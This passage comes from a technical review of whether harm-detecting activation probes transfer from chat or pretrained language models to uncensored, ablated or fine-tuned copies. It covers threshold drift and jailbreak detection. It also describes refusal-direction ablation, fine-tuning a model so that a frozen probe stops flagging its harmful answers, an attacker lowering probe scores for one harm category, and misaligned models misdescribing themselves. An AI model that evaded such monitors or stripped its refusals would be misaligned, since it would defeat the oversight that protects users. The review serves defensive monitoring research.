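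The threshold remained the larger problem. Lee and colleagues averaged the detector's accuracy on harmful prompts and its accuracy on harmless ones, so guessing would score 0.5. With the old threshold, the detector scored 0.602. Resetting the threshold with 100 harmless prompts from the tuned model raised the score to 0.713, which still leaves many errors.

Fine-tuning that isn't meant to remove refusals can also make a probe less accurate. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of routine update. The fine-tuning taught the models to follow general instructions, behave more safely or remove personal information from text. The probes' AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of measurements when the fine-tuning used standard adapters, which are small sets of added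 weights, and in 54% when the adapters were trained on a compressed model. Compression alone caused such a fall in only 1.9% of measurements.

Of the several kinds of probes Duan tested, those for harmful prompts lost at least 0.05 in 36% of measurements. Compression can account for very few of these losses, so fine-tuning must have damaged about half of the harmfulness probes it was tried on. Probes trained to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them lost that much in only 8% of measurements. Duan calls these "refusal-compliance" probes, although their labels describe the prompts and not the model's answers. The choice of training prompts may therefore affect how well a harm probe works after the model is changed, but this group had the smallest test set.

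Most of the signal was still present but had moved, and Duan recovered most of the lost performance by training new probes on the updated models. In a smaller set of tests, realigning the new activations without any labelled prompts fixed all 111 cases that needed fixing. This method would suit a host with plenty of unlabelled traffic and few labelled harmful requests, but nobody has tried it on an uncensored model.

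These results suggest that a probe trained on a chat model would lose some accuracy on a released fine-tune even if the maker had not changed the model's representation of harm. Released models have often had much more training than the models in these experiments. Dolphin 2.9 is even further removed because it wasn't built from the official chat model.

### Jailbreaks as patterns in a tensor

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis looked specifically for jailbreak prompts. They studied eight models, including the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, its chat version and mlabonne's ablated copy, in which Messenger found a weakened and rotated signal. The other five were pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-J and Mistral, and one model from the Mamba family, which processes text without attention.

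Their method keeps the activations at every token. At a given layer, a prompt produces a table with one row for each token and one column for each dimension of the activation. Stacking the tables for all N prompts gives a three-way array, or tensor, of size N × T × D, where T is the number of tokens and D the number of dimensions. Kadali and Papalexakis approximated each tensor as a sum of 20 simple components:

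X[n, t, d] ≈ Σ aᵣ[n] · bᵣ[t] · cᵣ[d], summed over r = 1 to 20.

Each component has a pattern across the dimensions (cᵣ), a profile of how strongly that pattern appears at each token position (bᵣ), and a weight for every prompt (aᵣ). The 20 weights for prompt n, one from each component, summarize that prompt. They replace 409,600 numbers for a prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

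Kadali and Papalexakis trained a small classifier on these summaries at each layer to separate jailbreaks from benign prompts. They did the same with the outputs of the attention components. F1 scores were consistently high in all eight models, including the ablated Llama, and the two kinds of prompt were already easy to separate in early layers.

The researchers decomposed each model's activations separately, so this shows that the ablated model contains a signal but doesn't show that a detector built for the original model can read it. The signal also may not represent harm. The decomposition uses no labels, so its components describe whatever varies most among the prompts, which may include their length and style. Most of the jailbreaks were role-plays or instructions to ignore the rules, which look quite unlike ordinary requests. The researchers didn't compare their results with a classifier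 that uses only the text. That comparison would be useful because the prompts separated easily in early layers, where the model has done little processing.

### Skipping layers in the ablated Llama

In the same paper's second experiment, Kadali and Papalexakis tried to stop jailbreaks in the ablated Llama by switching off the layers that responded most strongly to them. They chose an ablated model because a chat model's own refusals would have made it hard to tell what the method contributed.

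For each new prompt, the method takes a vector of activations, x, from each layer of the ablated model. It projects x onto the 20 patterns learned from the chat model, which form the columns of a matrix W, and passes the result to a logistic classifier:

z = Wᵀx, and p = σ(w · z + b),

where σ turns the score into a probability. If p exceeds 0.7, the model skips that layer when it processes the prompt.

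This is a linear probe in another form, because the classifier's score, w · (Wᵀx), equals (Ww) · x, the dot product of the activation with a single vector. That vector, Ww, is a sum of the chat model's 20 patterns, weighted by the classifier's weights. The whole probe was transferred only if those weights also came from the chat model. Kadali and Papalexakis don't specify which model's activations they used to train the final classifier. If they refitted it on the ablated model, the experiment shows only that the chat model's 20 patterns still capture a usable signal in the ablated model's activations.

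The test used 100 jailbreaks and 100 benign prompts. Skipping whole layers stopped 78 of the jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of the benign prompts intact. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 and left 92 intact.

The figure of 78 probably overstates the protection, because a jailbreak counted as stopped if the model's output was truncated, repetitive or incoherent. Skipping layers can easily cause such failures, and the paper doesn't separate them from coherent, harmless answers. It also doesn't report how many of the 100 prompts produced harmful output with no layers skipped, so readers can't tell how many of the 78 the method stopped. Some role-play prompts only set up a character, and even an ablated model may answer those harmlessly.

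The 94 intact benign answers are better evidence that the classifiers worked. If the classifiers had flagged as many layers for benign prompts as for jailbreaks, many benign answers would probably have broken too. So the classifiers must have distinguished the two kinds of prompt to some extent in the ablated model's activations. Counting the layers skipped for each kind would have shown this directly, as would a control that skipped the same number of layers at random.

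The test prompts were also close to the training prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis report that the jailbreaks in both sets came from the same public collection. They describe the test set as held out but mention no check for near-copies, and jailbreaks often circulate in many slightly different versions. Neither set included attacks written by an optimiser. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through were role-plays that kept repeating their instructions, so the method failed even on some attacks of the kind it was trained on.

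A more basic limitation is that the experiment compared benign prompts only with jailbreaks, which users of an ablated model don't need. A classifier that has learned to recognise elaborate role-plays may miss a plain request for malware, and the experiment had no separate class for such requests.

### Reading an unaltered copy instead

One developer avoided altered activations in an experiment with Falcon3-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters. Deleting the refusal direction while the model was running raised the number of harmful requests it answered from 2 to 94 out of 100. A two-stage detector then blocked 99 of the 100 requests.

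The detector ran on a second, unaltered copy of the model. Its first stage compared each prompt's activations with a signature the developer had learned from the unaltered model, made of six numbers from each of the last six layers. If a prompt looked suspicious, the unaltered copy generated a written verdict in the second stage. The ablated model received only the prompts that passed, so the result provides no evidence about whether the signature would work on the ablated model's own activations.

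The test used only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, from the same two collections as the training data. Even 99 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 95%. Another language model judged the outcomes, and nobody compared its judgements with a person's. The developer didn't test prompts designed to evade the signature.

Still, a host could use the same arrangement with any uncensored model, including a fine-tuned one. The detector would read the same activations and use the same threshold as before, since neither depends on the model that answers the user. But the host would have to keep a second model in memory and run every prompt through it, which would use up much of the memory and compute that a probe normally saves.

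## Probes carried from a pretrained model to its successors

The detectors in Llorente-Saguer's transfer test came from chat models. An operator could instead train a detector on the pretrained model, where a probe has fewer signs of refusal to rely on. This would suit the Dolphin models in particular, since their parent is a pretrained Llama. Tsatsos trained probes on four pretrained models and applied the probes unchanged to eight models made from those four. The probes ranked harmful and harmless prompts about as well on the successors as on the originals. None of the eight was an uncensored model, so the result applies to uncensored models only by analogy.

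### Four pretrained models and eight successors

The pretrained models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. One successor of each is the developer's chat model. The other is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the pretrained model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1. The distilled models are more like Dolphin, because Dolphin's makers also fine-tuned a pretrained model on example text.

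Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 short prompts that tests whether chat models refuse too readily. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, many containing alarming words, and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same words. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, keeping each safe type with its unsafe counterpart. For each group, he used only the other seven to choose the layer and train the probe, then tested the probe on that group.

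For each prompt, he averaged the activations over the last eight tokens, with no chat template. He standardised each coordinate and fitted a logistic regression. When he moved a probe to a successor, he kept the pretrained model's means and standard deviations, so no part of the probe adapted to the new model. The table gives the AUC of the old probe on each successor, followed by that of a refitted probe.

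| Pretrained model | Probe on its own model | Distilled successor, old / refitted | Chat successor, old / refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 0.872 / 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 0.925 / 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 0.926 / 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 0.938 / 0.948 |

When the probes were carried from the pretrained model to its successors, their AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. A classifier given only the prompt text reached 0.728 at best, so the probes were detecting more than vocabulary. Small losses remain possible, because the 95% interval for the distilled Llama extends down to −0.034. That interval is too narrow, since any two of the eight rounds shared most of their training prompts.

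The AUC also stayed level partly because the successors separated the prompts more cleanly, which offset the loss from reusing the original probe. In all eight cases, a refitted probe did better on the successor than the original probe had done on the pretrained model. On the Llama chat model, for instance, the original probe scored 0.925, above its 0.908 on the pretrained model but below the refitted probe's 0.948. An uncensored model may show no such improvement. In the ablated Llama that Messenger scanned, the refitted signal was weaker than the parent's, so any loss from reusing the parent's probe would have weakened detection further.

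The choice of XSTest may also have helped, since Duan's most stable probes were those trained on it. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary XSTest probes became clearly less accurate after a small amount of fine-tuning on refusals.

### New prompts and old thresholds

Tsatsos also trained each probe on all of XSTest and tested it on prompts from other sources. He used 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal, along with 500 everyday instructions from Alpaca. The probes ranked toxic prompts above everyday ones with AUCs of at least 0.944. They did much worse at ranking toxic prompts above the harmless ones that sound harmful, with AUCs between 0.669 and 0.840 on the pretrained models. The text-only classifier scored 0.640, only slightly below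 the Llama probe's 0.669. This partly agrees with Wang and colleagues, who found that such probes rely on wording.

Moving the probes to the successors again changed AUC only slightly, by −0.015 to +0.053. The false alarm rate changed more. A logistic regression's default threshold is a score of zero, where it estimates that a prompt is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. At this threshold, the probes on the pretrained models flagged 59 to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of the everyday ones, but also 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled successors, they flagged 38 to 68% of these harmful-sounding prompts.

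A threshold can also fail when only the prompts change. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. If he set the thresholds on the same prompts used to train the probes, as his description suggests, part of the drop comes from overfitting, because a probe usually gives its training examples more extreme scores than new ones.

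Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how far off a probe's threshold becomes when the model changes. They trained probes on six pretrained models, using activations averaged over every token of 3,200 prompts from the Aegis 2.0 safety dataset. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to that model's chat version.

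| Model family | AUC, pretrained / chat | False alarms multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, pretrained / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.917 / 0.911 | 17.4 | 39.6% / 79.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.920 / 0.921 | 6.8 | 41.3% / 68.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.917 / 0.921 | 3.1 | 38.0% / 57.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.916 / 0.921 | 2.4 | 42.0% / 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.917 / 0.921 | 2.2 | 41.1% / 53.5% |
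| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.909 / 0.913 | 1.6 | 37.1% / 42.7% |

In Mistral, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by only 0.006. (The multipliers are averages over 1,000 splits of the harmless prompts, so they differ slightly from the ratio of the two rates.) The detectors caught more harmful prompts on the chat models, but only because they flagged more prompts of every kind.

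If harmless scores are normally distributed, a 1% false-alarm rate puts the threshold about 2.3 standard deviations above their mean, and a 15% rate puts it about 1.0 above. So if the spread stayed the same, Mistral's harmless scores rose by about 1.3 standard deviations. The harmful scores must have risen by a similar amount, or the AUC would have changed more. Shire and Kim tested this kind of explanation on 63 later measurements. A shift in the mean alone predicted the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of them, and a shift combined with a change in spread did so in 90.5%.

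Scores can also move the other way. When Shire and Kim carried a probe from one version of Mistral's chat model to the next, it caught 36.5% of harmful prompts instead of 73.8%, and false alarms nearly disappeared. The AUC fell by just 0.004.

The right threshold for a probe can change a lot even when the activations shift almost at right angles to the probe. After 25 steps of safety fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Lee and colleagues also used, the average harmless activation in pretrained Mistral had moved by a distance of 51 in standardised coordinates. The cosine between this shift and the probe was only 0.04, but the shift was large enough to move the average about 2 units along the probe (51 × 0.04). At the worst layer, false alarms rose to 21 times the target rate. With the same amount of tuning on Alpaca, they reached at most 1.6 times the target.

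Resetting the threshold worked much better for Shire and Kim than it had for Lee and colleagues. They used 1,000 stored harmless prompts to bring the false-alarm rate on the updated models back to within 2% of its target. The probe then caught 35.1% of harmful prompts on Mistral's chat model, slightly below the 39.6% it caught on the pretrained model. On the other models, it caught about as many as before or more. The updated models were trained to chat but not to comply with harmful requests, which may be why resetting the threshold worked so well.

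The maker of an uncensored model controls its weights and could try to defeat a known probe. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who fine-tunes a model so that the probe gives lower scores to one category of harmful prompts. For one of the three categories they tried, the attack succeeded in three of five runs, reducing detection by at least ten percentage points even after they reset the threshold. Checks based on AUC and on harmless prompts showed nothing unusual, but a set of labelled harmful prompts, sorted by category, exposed each successful attack.

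### Information that a chat model refuses to give

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, had already carried probes from pretrained models to chat models, though their probes predict numbers rather than detect harm. They gave each model a sentence saying that a document describes some country, occupation, political figure or invented person. They then used a linear regression on the last token's activation to predict the number the model would give for a sensitive attribute, such as the average IQ of a country's population.

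The pretrained models answered these questions directly. Their chat versions usually refused, so Shrivastava and Holtzman used jailbreaks to get answers. They applied the pretrained model's regression, unchanged, to the chat model's activations and measured how well its predictions correlated with the jailbroken answers. For many attributes of countries and occupations, this regression predicted the answers about as well as one trained on the chat model. It often did much worse for political figures and invented names, although in many of those cases the regression trained on the chat model also did poorly.

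This suggests that a model can learn to refuse a question and still keep the information behind the answer. But the evidence covers only three small chat models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 6B), and Shrivastava and Holtzman reported the best layer for each attribute, which makes the results look better. A correlation, like the AUC, does not change when all the scores shift by the same amount, so the study provides no evidence about thresholds.

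Probes seem to transfer less well in the opposite direction, from a chat model to its pretrained version. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes probes trained on chat models that had AUCs of at least 0.97 on their training distribution. On the pretrained versions, the AUC was only 0.717 for Mistral and 0.700 for Llama. These probes read the model's answers, so the comparison with Tsatsos isn't exact. The AUC probably dropped because the probes relied partly on signals that chat training had created or strengthened. A detector moved from Meta's official chat model to Dolphin could have a similar problem.

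### Rotation and the cosine rule

Tsatsos also measured how far the safety direction, his name for the line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, had rotated in each successor. Distillation rotated it by 30.5° to 35.1°, and chat training by 17.1° to 33.6°. Larger rotations were not associated with larger losses in AUC.

To test whether the safety direction had turned unusually far, he built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety. For 35 of them, he divided the eight prompt groups into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three separated prompts by whether they began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or were longer than the median. In three of the four families, distillation turned the safety direction slightly more than any of the 35 group-based directions. In the fourth, it turned the safety direction less than all 35. The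 direction for prompt length turned further than the safety direction in every family. Distillation therefore seems to turn directions in general, with no special effect on the safety direction.

The earlier estimates for fine-tuned models assumed that a turn of θ leaves an old probe a share cos θ of the separation. To derive this rule, suppose the successor's harmful and harmless averages lie a distance D apart along a direction u of length one, and each class has the same spread s in every direction. An old probe with weights w, also of length one, makes an angle θ with u. The difference between the two average scores is

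w · (D u) = D cos θ.

The spread of the scores is still s, so the old probe has a separation of (D/s) cos θ, while a refitted probe along u has D/s.

In the distilled Llama, the refitted probe's AUC of 0.930 corresponds to a separation of 2.09. The safety direction had turned by 35.1° (cosine 0.82), so the rule predicts a separation of 1.71 and an AUC of 0.886. Tsatsos measured an AUC of 0.897.

On all four distilled models, the old probes kept more of the separation than the rule predicts (88 to 98%, compared with a predicted 82 to 86%). On the chat models, they kept more than predicted in some cases and less in others. Even the distillation result comes from four values with wide intervals, so it could be partly luck.

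Unequal spread can explain why a probe would keep more of its separation than the rule predicts. Suppose the pretrained model's averages differ by 4 units along one axis, with a spread of 1. In the successor, they also differ by 2.31 units along a second axis, which turns the line between them by 30°. The old probe uses only the first axis, so its separation is still 4. If the spread along the second axis is also 1, the best refitted probe has a separation of 4.62, and the old probe keeps 87% of that, as the rule predicts. But if the spread along the second axis is 5, that axis adds little separation, so the best refitted probe reaches only 4.03 and the old one keeps 99%.

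Weakness in the refitted probes could also raise the share. Tsatsos estimated thousands of weights from about 400 prompts, so his refitted probes probably fell short of the best possible ones. In addition, he measured the angle between differences of means, but his probes were logistic regressions, which needn't point along those differences.

### Predictions for uncensored models

Applying the cosine rule to Messenger's scan gives a rough estimate of how a detector trained on the official chat model would perform on three uncensored models. The last two columns are predictions, and nobody has measured the actual values.

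| Uncensored model | Refitted separation | Cosine with chat model's direction | Predicted separation of old probe | Predicted AUC of old probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated Gemma 2 9B, layer 33 | 4.01 | 0.83 | 3.33 | 0.99 |
| Ablated Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | 2.42 | 0.55 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Dolphin 2.9 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The rule is probably too pessimistic for the two ablated models, because deletion also narrows the spread of the old probe's scores. If deletion is the only change, an old difference-of-means probe does as well as a refitted one, and the ablated Llama's AUC would be about 0.96. The true AUC may lie between 0.83 and 0.96, depending on how much the later layers recompute. Llorente-Saguer's transfer results support the higher end.

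Dolphin has no such protection, so an AUC of 0.64, slightly better than guessing, is possible. But the figure depends heavily on the prompts. On Messenger's other set of harmful and harmless requests, Dolphin's separation was 4.05, and the predicted AUC with the same cosine would be 0.86. A probe trained on Dolphin's actual parent, the pretrained Llama 3 8B, might do better than either figure.

DarkIdol's cosine is unknown, but even with a rotation of 54.4°, the average in Tian and colleagues' fine-tuned models, the old probe would still have an AUC of about 0.99. These estimates cover only ranking, and Shire and Kim's results show that the old threshold could fail on any of these models.

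### Conflicting measurements of pretrained Llama

The prediction for Dolphin relies on Messenger's scanner, which gave a lower result than two other probes on a closely related model, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. The scanner's separation was 0.69, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.69, while Tsatsos's probe had an AUC of 0.908 and Shire and Kim's had 0.917. Messenger attributes Dolphin's low score to a lack of safety training, an explanation that depends on the low figure for pretrained Llama.

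The scanner's method likely accounts for much of the gap. The choice of prompts can also make a large difference. On the OR-Bench comparison, Tsatsos's own Llama probe had an AUC of 0.669, equivalent to a separation of only 0.62. But Messenger's prompts are not especially hard, since their separation in the chat version of Llama was 5.67. The scanner also measured a far higher separation in the pretrained Gemma 2 9B than in the pretrained Llama, 5.29 against 0.69, whereas Shire and Kim's AUCs for the same two models were almost equal.

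Unlike Tsatsos, Messenger used activations without standardising them, read one token instead of eight, used 16 pairs of prompts instead of 450 prompts, and took a difference of means instead of fitting a probe.

A small sample can't by itself explain such a low score, because the scanner tests each direction on the prompts that produced it, which inflates the score. If 4,096 coordinates varied independently with equal standard deviations and contained no harm signal, the averages of two 16-prompt classes would still differ by chance by about 0.35 standard deviations in a typical coordinate. Over all the coordinates, this adds up to 0.35 × √4096, or about 23 standard deviations, and the scanner would report a separation of about that size. Matched pairs would reduce this figure because their prompts have much in common, but a score as low as 0.69 still suggests that a few directions account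 for most of the variation in Llama's activations.

Unscaled coordinates could produce this situation, because language models often have a few coordinates with very large values. Suppose one coordinate carries a harm signal with a separation of 2 and a spread of 1, while another carries no signal and has a spread of 100. With 16 prompts in each class, the class averages would typically differ by about 35 in the second coordinate by chance. The difference of means would then point almost entirely along that coordinate, and the measured separation would be about 0.35. Standardising the same data first would give a separation of about 2.

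Tsatsos saw signs of this problem in his own data. Without scaling, the cosine between the safety directions of the pretrained Llama and its distilled successor varied from 0.84 to 0.99 depending on the prompts he used. With scaling, it stayed close to 0.82. Using a fitted probe may matter for the same reason, because logistic regression can give a noisy coordinate little weight, whereas a difference of means can't.

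The choice of token probably contributes too. In a short question about building an explosive device at home, the last eight tokens include the words naming the device. A detector that reads only the question mark depends on the model having carried that information forward. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probes reading the last token of OLMo-3, a recent open model, made more errors on the pretrained version than on the chat-trained ones, however many labelled examples the probes had. Those probes tested for truth, not harm, but the results suggest that pretrained models represent some properties less clearly at the last token.

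Formatting might further widen the gap between pretrained and chat models if Messenger wrapped only the chat models' prompts in a template. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison by giving both versions identical input tokens, including the template.

Messenger's 95% interval for the pretrained Llama runs from 0.76 to 2.70, which includes the higher figures of 1.9 and 2.0 but not his own result of 0.69. The interval is probably too high, because each resample contained only about ten different pairs, and fewer pairs produce larger differences by chance.

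Unscaled coordinates are the most plausible main cause, since they can produce a low score even when the signal is clear. But this explanation is incomplete, because the same method gave high scores to the pretrained Gemma and to Llama's own chat version. In those two models, the harm signal may be large enough to outweigh the noisy coordinates, or those coordinates may vary less at the final token. Rerunning the scan on the pretrained Llama and changing one part of the method at a time could test these explanations.

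The same problem could affect the cosines behind the predictions for uncensored models, because Messenger doesn't mention scaling when he describes how he computed them either. A few large coordinates can make two directions look more alike than they are, or less alike if chance differences in those coordinates vary between the models. Dolphin's cosine of 0.38 is especially doubtful, because its measured separation is weak and chance differences therefore affect the direction more. Testing a chat model's probe directly on Dolphin would avoid the problem, since it doesn't require estimating the angle.

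## Detecting harmful answers instead of harmful prompts

Most of the detectors tested on altered models read the prompt, before the model writes anything. A detector can also read the activations while the model writes its answer. A jailbreak can disguise a request, but a useful answer usually has to spell out the harmful content. *Align in Depth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that harmful intent should therefore be easier to recognise from the answer than from the prompt. An attacker can still disguise the answer by asking for it in a cipher. Reading the answer as it is written also lets a host stop it partway through.

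### How an answer differs from a prompt

When a parent model and its uncensored copy read the same prompt, they process the same tokens, so any difference in their activations comes from the weights. Once they start to answer, their activations also depend on the tokens each has already written. Uncensoring changes those tokens as well as the weights, because the copy writes instructions where the parent would have written a refusal.

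A probe trained to tell a chat model's answers to harmful prompts from its answers to harmless ones may learn only to recognise refusals, because the model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts. An uncensored copy of the model helps with both kinds of request, so a probe that detects refusals would score its harmful answers as harmless.

The designer can avoid this by feeding the parent harmful answers that another model wrote. The parent processes them as if they were its own, which produces internal states it would seldom reach by itself. A probe trained this way has harmful answers in its training data, though none written by the copy. Two tests would show whether the probe transfers to the copy. The first would run the same written answers through both models, changing only the weights θ. The second would let the copy write its own answers, changing the answer y as well.

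There is some reason to expect a loss of accuracy, because the answer probes in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* became much less accurate when they were transferred from chat models to the pretrained versions.

An answer also gives a detector many more chances to raise a false alarm. If the detector checks every token and wrongly flags 0.1% of them independently, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, of harmless 500-token answers. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores. Designers often average the scores over the answer instead of flagging it for a single token.

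### Six models with emergent misalignment

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, moved answer probes between six copies of the chat model Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. They tuned each copy on one narrow set of harmful examples: insecure code, risky financial advice, or bad advice on medicine, extreme sports, legal matters or security. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which the harmful behaviour spreads to subjects the training data didn't cover.

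To measure the spread, Weckauff and colleagues asked each model 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics. GPT-4o mini rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). When the researchers kept only the worst of ten answers to each question, 65 to 97% of those answers scored above 3, depending on the model.

The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of an answer, then trained a logistic regression probe at every eighth layer to separate answers rated 3 or higher from the rest. On held-out answers from the same model, these probes had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.95. The researchers also applied each model's probe to the other five models, and it did better than chance in all 30 ordered pairs. Probes worked best around layers 32 to 48, both on their own model and on the others. The researchers describe these layers as the middle of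 the network.

So a probe for harmful answers that was trained on one altered model can work on another. But no pair included the unaltered Qwen, which is the model a host would usually have built its detector on. The unaltered model may have given too few harmful answers to train a probe, since Weckauff and colleagues required at least five examples of each class in every round of cross-validation.

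The transfer results may also be too favourable, because all six models answered the same 350 questions. If certain questions tend to draw harmful answers from every model, a probe can do well on a new model by recognising the question. Training the transferred probes on some of the questions and testing them on the rest would have ruled this out.

The angles between the models' harm directions suggest that a probe works less well when transferred to another model. Among the models tuned on financial, medical and sports advice, the cosines between these directions averaged 0.65 to 0.81 across layers. If a refitted probe has an AUC of 0.90 on one of these models, then by the cosine rule a probe from one of the other two would have an AUC of about 0.80 at the lower cosine and 0.85 at the higher one. The researchers don't report testing old thresholds.

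Asking these models about themselves would not have been a substitute for the probe. The models tuned on insecure code, legal advice and security advice gave many harmful answers, but when asked to choose between two descriptions of themselves, they always chose the well-behaved AI system over the badly behaved one. The other three nearly always chose the badly behaved one. Harm probes transferred between models with better-than-chance results, both within each of these groups and across them. In every model, the direction for harmful answers was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the model's assessment of itself.

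### Probes on an ablated model's answers

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes answer probes on a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct that was uncensored in the ordinary sense, by ablation with Heretic. The researchers wanted to make this model safer by training it against the probes, so most of their experiments do the opposite of uncensoring. They also used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which never had a moderation mechanism.

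The probes read the residual stream at the tokens of the answer. They were trained on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset of labelled answers, and each token received the label of the whole answer. On held-out BeaverTails answers, the best layer's probe had an AUC of 0.89 for the ablated Llama and 0.88 for Mistral.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model to lower its probe scores. At each step the model wrote answers, and a probe scored every token with z = w · h + b, where a positive z means harmful. The loss was the average over tokens of

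max(0, 1 + z),

which is zero once a token's score is −1 or lower. A second term kept the model's behaviour on ordinary instructions close to the original. Some runs used a single linear probe, and others used 16 nonlinear probes together, any of which could mark a token as harmful.

To find out whether this training had hidden the signal, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models. The table gives the AUC for Llama on four kinds of test data, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples of each. The probes were fitted only on BeaverTails. The researchers trained the models in the last two rows against probes that they kept updating during training.

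| Model | BeaverTails | Answers written by the ablated Llama | ClearHarm against harmless prompts | FORTRESS against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated Llama | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Trained against one linear probe | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Trained against 16 nonlinear probes | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The 0.98 in the first row is the most useful figure for a host, because it means a probe trained on other models' text could recognise harmful answers that the ablated model had written itself. The test was fairly easy, because the harmful answers responded to harmful requests and the harmless ones to ordinary instructions, so the difference in subject alone would have helped the probe. Choosing the best layer for each test also raises the figures a little.

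All the probes in the table are refitted, so they show that the signal exists in the ablated model. The researchers had both the original Llama 3 8B Instruct and its ablated copy, but they didn't test a probe from the original on the copy. They also report no AUC for the original, so their results don't show whether ablation weakened the signal in answers.

They did, however, test an old probe against models trained to evade it. In some runs, they froze the probe at the start. The training loss soon fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers, with an average harmfulness above 0.40 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. StrongREJECT is an automated grader that scores both willingness to help and the usefulness of the help.

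The frozen probe failed mainly because scores for harmful and harmless answers had both fallen, which put the harmful average on the harmless side of the probe's threshold. The two groups were still separable when the researchers plotted the activations along the probe's direction and one other. An operator could have noticed the drop from the harmless scores alone, and resetting the threshold might have restored much of the probe's performance. This attack was cruder than Shire and Kim's because it lowered the scores of all answers, not just those in one harmful category.

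When the researchers kept updating the probe, the training did change the model's behaviour. On 40 harmful requests, the ablated Llama's average harmfulness fell from 0.76 to 0.22 with one linear probe and to 0.05 with the 16 nonlinear probes. The trained models rarely refused. Instead, they often wrote broken text or took the request to mean something harmless. For example, one answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb" dish.

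The updated probes' weight vectors rotated by up to about 90° over this training. A probe that keeps training can rotate much further than the harm direction it detects, because many different weight vectors can classify the same data well. If the harm direction itself had rotated as far, the original probe would have become useless.

The researchers also tried to undo the safety gains by fine-tuning the models on 400 conversations, with a harmful share between zero and 100%. Even entirely harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of the model trained against 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama 3 8B Instruct barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.12. Once 20% of the conversations were harmful, the original model reached 0.86. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that their training had added only a small update to an ablated model, and that further tuning overrode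 it.

That test scored the models' answers and didn't apply any probes. The original Llama's answer probe would be worth testing on the tuned copies, because they are uncensored versions of the same model.

### Recognising harm and producing it

The experiments on harmfulness and refusal directions showed that a model may represent the harm in a request and still answer it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model needs the same weights to recognise harm as to write a harmful answer. They removed the weights that most supported harmful answers and checked which abilities remained.

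To find these weights, they first collected harmful answers from a version of each model that could no longer refuse. If L is the negative log-probability of such an answer and W a single weight, the weight's score is

I = W · ∂L/∂W.

Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W, so L changes by roughly −W · ∂L/∂W, which is −I. If this score I is strongly negative, removing the weight should therefore make the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. They removed about 0.0005 to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion weights.

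The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers, even when the researchers also disabled refusal and wrote the first words of a harmful answer for them. In that situation, the models often produced repetitive nonsense. They mostly kept their scores on general tests, but followed instructions less well and refused too often.

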